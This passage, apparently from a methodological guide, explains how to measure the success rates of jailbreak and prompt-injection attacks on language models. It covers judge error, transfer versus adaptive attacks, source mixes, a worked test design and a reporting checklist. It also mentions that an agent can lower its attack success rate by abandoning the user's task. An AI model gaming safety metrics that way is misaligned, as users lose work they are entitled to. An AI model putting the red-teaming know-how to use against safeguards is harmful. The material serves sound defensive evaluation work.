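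Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone could achieve by sending 160 harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model without any jailbreak. They sampled 50 replies per request at a high temperature, and at least one reply counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. In another study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, although that study used a different judge.

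Rates can be invalid even when the number of attempts is the same. Some of those 160 requests, for example, were barely harmful. Of the ten in the political activities category, only one would clearly have broken OpenAI's usage policy if a model had complied, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

A judge's errors can also create a difference between equally safe systems:

expected success rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

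Here α is the true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of real breaches that the judge flags, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of harmless replies that it flags. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, α is 50% for both of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This would happen if the judge flagged 76% of the breaches and 16% of the harmless replies from one system, but 90% and 30% from the other.

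Using the same judge for both systems therefore isn't enough, because the choice of judge can change which system has the higher success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

"Safer" can also refer to more than one probability. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack succeeded 8.75% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.02% against Fable 5. But Fable 5.1 answered 76.4% of the matched attack prompts, while Fable 5 answered only 56.1%. Adjusted for that difference, the success rates were 12.1% and 9.7%, a much smaller relative gap. Someone who wants to know how often an attack gets through should use the unadjusted rates. The adjusted rates are closer to measuring how well each model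 resists once it engages with a request, though the two models may have engaged with different prompts.

### A fixed set developed against one of the models

Suppose the developer collects attacks that beat the current model and runs them on both the current model and the new one. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, developed on the system under test, from transfer attacks, developed on another system. The collected attacks are direct attacks on the current model but transfer attacks on the new one, so the comparison lacks conceptual coherence for the claim that the new model is safer, even with identical text and a perfect judge. Using the current model's re-run rate as the baseline doesn't solve this, because the attacks were still collected for beating that model.

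The same set can support a narrower comparison. If the attacks are circulating online and the developer wants to know which model would better resist someone copying them, it doesn't matter which model was used to build them.

Developing attacks against both models and comparing how each does on the attacks built for the other would tend to exaggerate their difference in robustness. Attacks that beat the more robust model are usually stronger, so the weaker model would face stronger attacks than the robust one. A better source of attacks is a third model unrelated to either, or a writer that gets no feedback from any defender.

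Giving both models the same test can also become unfair later. In another of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, if the new model's developer had trained it on the test set, the two models' scores would no longer measure the same thing.

### How the mix of sources changes the score

Testers often pool attacks from several source models to avoid depending on one. The score then depends on the share of attacks that comes from each source. Suppose attacks from a strong source succeed against defender X 12% of the time and attacks from a weak source succeed 0.5% of the time. If 10% of the pool comes from the strong source, X fails 1.65% of the tests. If half does, X fails 6.25%, although X itself hasn't changed.

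The mix can also change which of two defenders looks safer. Suppose the same sources' attacks succeed against defender Y 6% and 2% of the time:

| Share of tests from the strong source (illustrative) | X fails | Y fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.65% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 6.25% | 4.0% |

Real attack pools tend to contain few attacks built on strong models, because few attacks on those models succeed. In the 2026 competition, people broke Gemini 2.5 Pro about 28 times as often as Claude Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues limited the number of attacks per model and scenario, which reduced that ratio to about 8 to 1 in the re-run.

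No mix of attack sources is correct for every purpose, not even the simple one of equal numbers from each, so testers should publish the result for each source separately. If they need a single number, they can weight the sources to match the attacks they expect and state the weights.

### What resistance to old attacks leaves open

If a model fails on an attack built for another model, that is evidence of weakness, provided that the failure recurs and a person confirms it. Resistance to the same attack is much weaker evidence of robustness, because an attacker can start with the stored attacks and then try others. The stored set's success rate is therefore only a minimum for how often a determined attacker would succeed.

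Attacks developed against a specific model can succeed far more often than existing attacks. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This model resisted known prompt injections much better than its predecessor, and the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks specifically against it, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time.

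The testers developed these attacks on a random subset of the tasks in a simulated workplace and measured them on the rest, so the increase can't come from fitting the attacks to particular tasks. The attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging systems. The test covered only one model, now two years old, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) found the same problem in 12 published defences that had looked much stronger against fixed or weak attacks.

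### Fixed or adaptive tests?

Fixed tests are easy to repeat, and anyone with the same texts and settings can check the result. They also allow paired comparisons and let a developer check whether an update has brought back an old fault. Their main disadvantage is that they can no longer distinguish between models once those models resist the known attacks. This is one reason CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends contests in which people keep inventing new attacks.

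Adaptive tests cost much more. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack on each of several defences for a small Qwen model. On average, the fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time and the adaptive ones 41.8%. But the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, because running the adaptive attacks on every case would have cost too much. They chose those 40 because they were vulnerable, so part of the 20-point gap may come from the choice of cases. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 would have separated the effect of the cases from the effect of the attacks.

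Adaptive tests are also harder to make fair, because the tester has to put equal effort into attacking each model, and effort can be measured in several ways. In the 2026 competition, between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro received 19,600 attempts and Opus 4.5 received 12,000. Dividing successes by attempts adjusts for the number of attempts, but not for which models the most skilled attackers spent their time on.

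Giving an automated attacker the same number of attempts against each model can hide large differences. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) describes two models, one that fails on the first attempt and another that fails on the tenth. With a limit of ten attempts, the attack's success rate is 100% against both. The paper proposes measuring the computation an attack needs instead. GCG needed 20 times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters as on one with 0.5 billion. However, the larger model has about 14 times as many parameters, and each step of the attack needs more computation in roughly that proportion. Much of the difference therefore comes from the computation needed to run the larger model, not from better resistance.

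Computation is a sensible measure for attackers who run their own copy of a model. For someone attacking the shop's assistant through its website, the number of messages or their price matters more. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) suggests reporting how many attempts an attacker would need to succeed on, say, 90% of harmful requests. Two attackers with similar success on the first attempt can need very different numbers of attempts to reach that level. The method extrapolates this figure from a small number of attempts, so testers should check it with a longer run where possible.

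A sensible compromise is to use fixed tests to compare defenders on known attacks and to run an adaptive test on each defender before claiming it is robust.

### A worked design

Suppose the shop is choosing between four models, one from each of the families A, B, C and D. The figures in this example are invented.

The testers write 200 harmful goals, each with a criterion for success, and people check that complying would be harmful. The testers pick one model from each of families A, B and C to write the attacks. They first try out each model against a weak reference model to check that it can write attacks and doesn't refuse to. Each one then writes a test for every goal, which gives 600 tests. The testers replace duplicates and tests that no longer match their goal, but they don't use any defender's answers to decide which tests to keep.

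Each defender takes each test five times, for a total of 12,000 replies. These are the success rates:

| Writer's family | Defender A | Defender B | Defender C | Defender D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 20% | 8% | 26% |
| B | 18% | 23% | 14% | 32% |
| C | 15% | 23% | 8% | 29% |
| All tests | 14% | 22% | 10% | 29% |
| All except A's tests | 16.5% | 23% | 11% | 30.5% |

In three cells, the writer and defender share a family. The effect of sharing a family is clearest in the comparison of defenders A and C. C leads A by 1 point on tests from A's family, by 4 on tests from B, which is related to neither, and by 7 on tests from C's own family. A tester with only one writer could have reported any of these gaps, depending on which writer it was.

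The last row is a leave-one-family-out score. Removing A's tests raises defender A's failure rate by 2.5 points. It also raises defender D's rate by 1.5 points, and since no writer comes from D's family, that rise must come from the remaining tests being harder. So only about 1 point of A's rise comes from its family connection. For this correction to work, the testers must rescore every defender on the same reduced set. If they dropped only each defender's own-family cell, B's rate would fall from 22% to 21.5% just because B's family wrote the hardest tests.

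Running each test several times improves precision, but the gain is limited. Suppose a tenth of the tests work 80% of the time and the rest 5%, as in the earlier example with 1,000 messages. With 200 tests in a cell, the standard error is 2.3 points with one trial per test and 1.8 with five. Even unlimited trials would leave it at 1.6, because the choice of tests also involves chance. Once each test has a few trials, adding goals helps more than adding trials. The own-family effect (δ) in this grid is 3 points, and its standard error would be about 1.2, so a study half this size might fail to detect it.

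In the adaptive test, the three writers act as attackers that see the defender's replies. Each gets ten attempts at each of 100 goals against each defender. The testers draw the goals at random rather than choosing ones on which a defender has already failed. Suppose at least one attacker succeeds on 35 of the goals against defender A and on 55 against defender C. C did better than A on the fixed tests but worse here, so the testers can say that C is safer against the stored attacks and that A is harder to break with up to 30 attempts per goal. They can't say that either is safer overall. They also can't compare C's 55% with its 10% on the fixed tests, because the 55% is the share of goals reached within 30 attempts and the 10% is the share of single attempts that succeeded.

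Finally, people check the judge. For each defender, they review 100 fixed-test replies that the judge flagged as breaches and 100 that it passed, without seeing the verdict or the defender's name. The corrected success rate is

(share flagged × share of those confirmed) + (share passed × share of those that were really breaches)

Suppose the reviewers confirm 70 of the 100 flagged replies from defender A and find one missed breach among the 100 passed. A's rate falls from 14% to 10.7%. For defender C, they confirm 90 and find three missed breaches, so its rate rises from 10% to 11.7% and is now higher than A's. But three breaches in 100 gives only a very rough estimate, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 8%, so the new order is no more reliable than the old one. The testers would have to review many more of the passed replies before ranking A and C.

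### What to report

Chouldechova and colleagues found that many studies don't explain clearly how they calculated their success rates, and had to run experiments of their own because the published records weren't detailed enough. A reader who wants to apply a result to another model needs at least the following:

- The claim the test is meant to support, and the criterion for success, with examples of borderline replies.
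- The exact defender, including its version, system prompt, tools, reasoning setting and any guard or fallback model, and the date of the test.
- The models that wrote, rewrote and judged the tests, some evidence of the attackers' ability, and how the testers counted attacker refusals.
- How the testers selected the tests, which models' failures they used, and how many candidates they discarded.
- The number of tests from each source model and writer, with separate results for each.
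- The number of attempts per test, the rule for stopping and the denominator of every rate, preferably with success after one, five and ten attempts. When CAISI tried five hijacking tasks 25 times each, average success rose from 57% to 80%.
- The re-run rate of any attacks selected for having succeeded.
- The adaptive attacker's knowledge and budget, and any defence it didn't test. Alotaibi and Ahmed used attackers that knew the defence they faced, and named the one defence they couldn't afford to test adaptively.
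- The judge's errors on each defender, as measured by people.
- Results for each kind of harm. CAISI's average of 57% covered tasks as different as sending an innocuous email and running a malicious program.
- How well the defender does its ordinary work, both with and without attacks. He and colleagues point out that an agent can lower its attack success rate by abandoning the user's task.
- Margins of error that treat the tests, rather than the repeated trials, as the independent observations.
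- The outcome of every attempt, even if the attack texts are too dangerous to publish, so that others can recalculate the rates with a different mix of sources.
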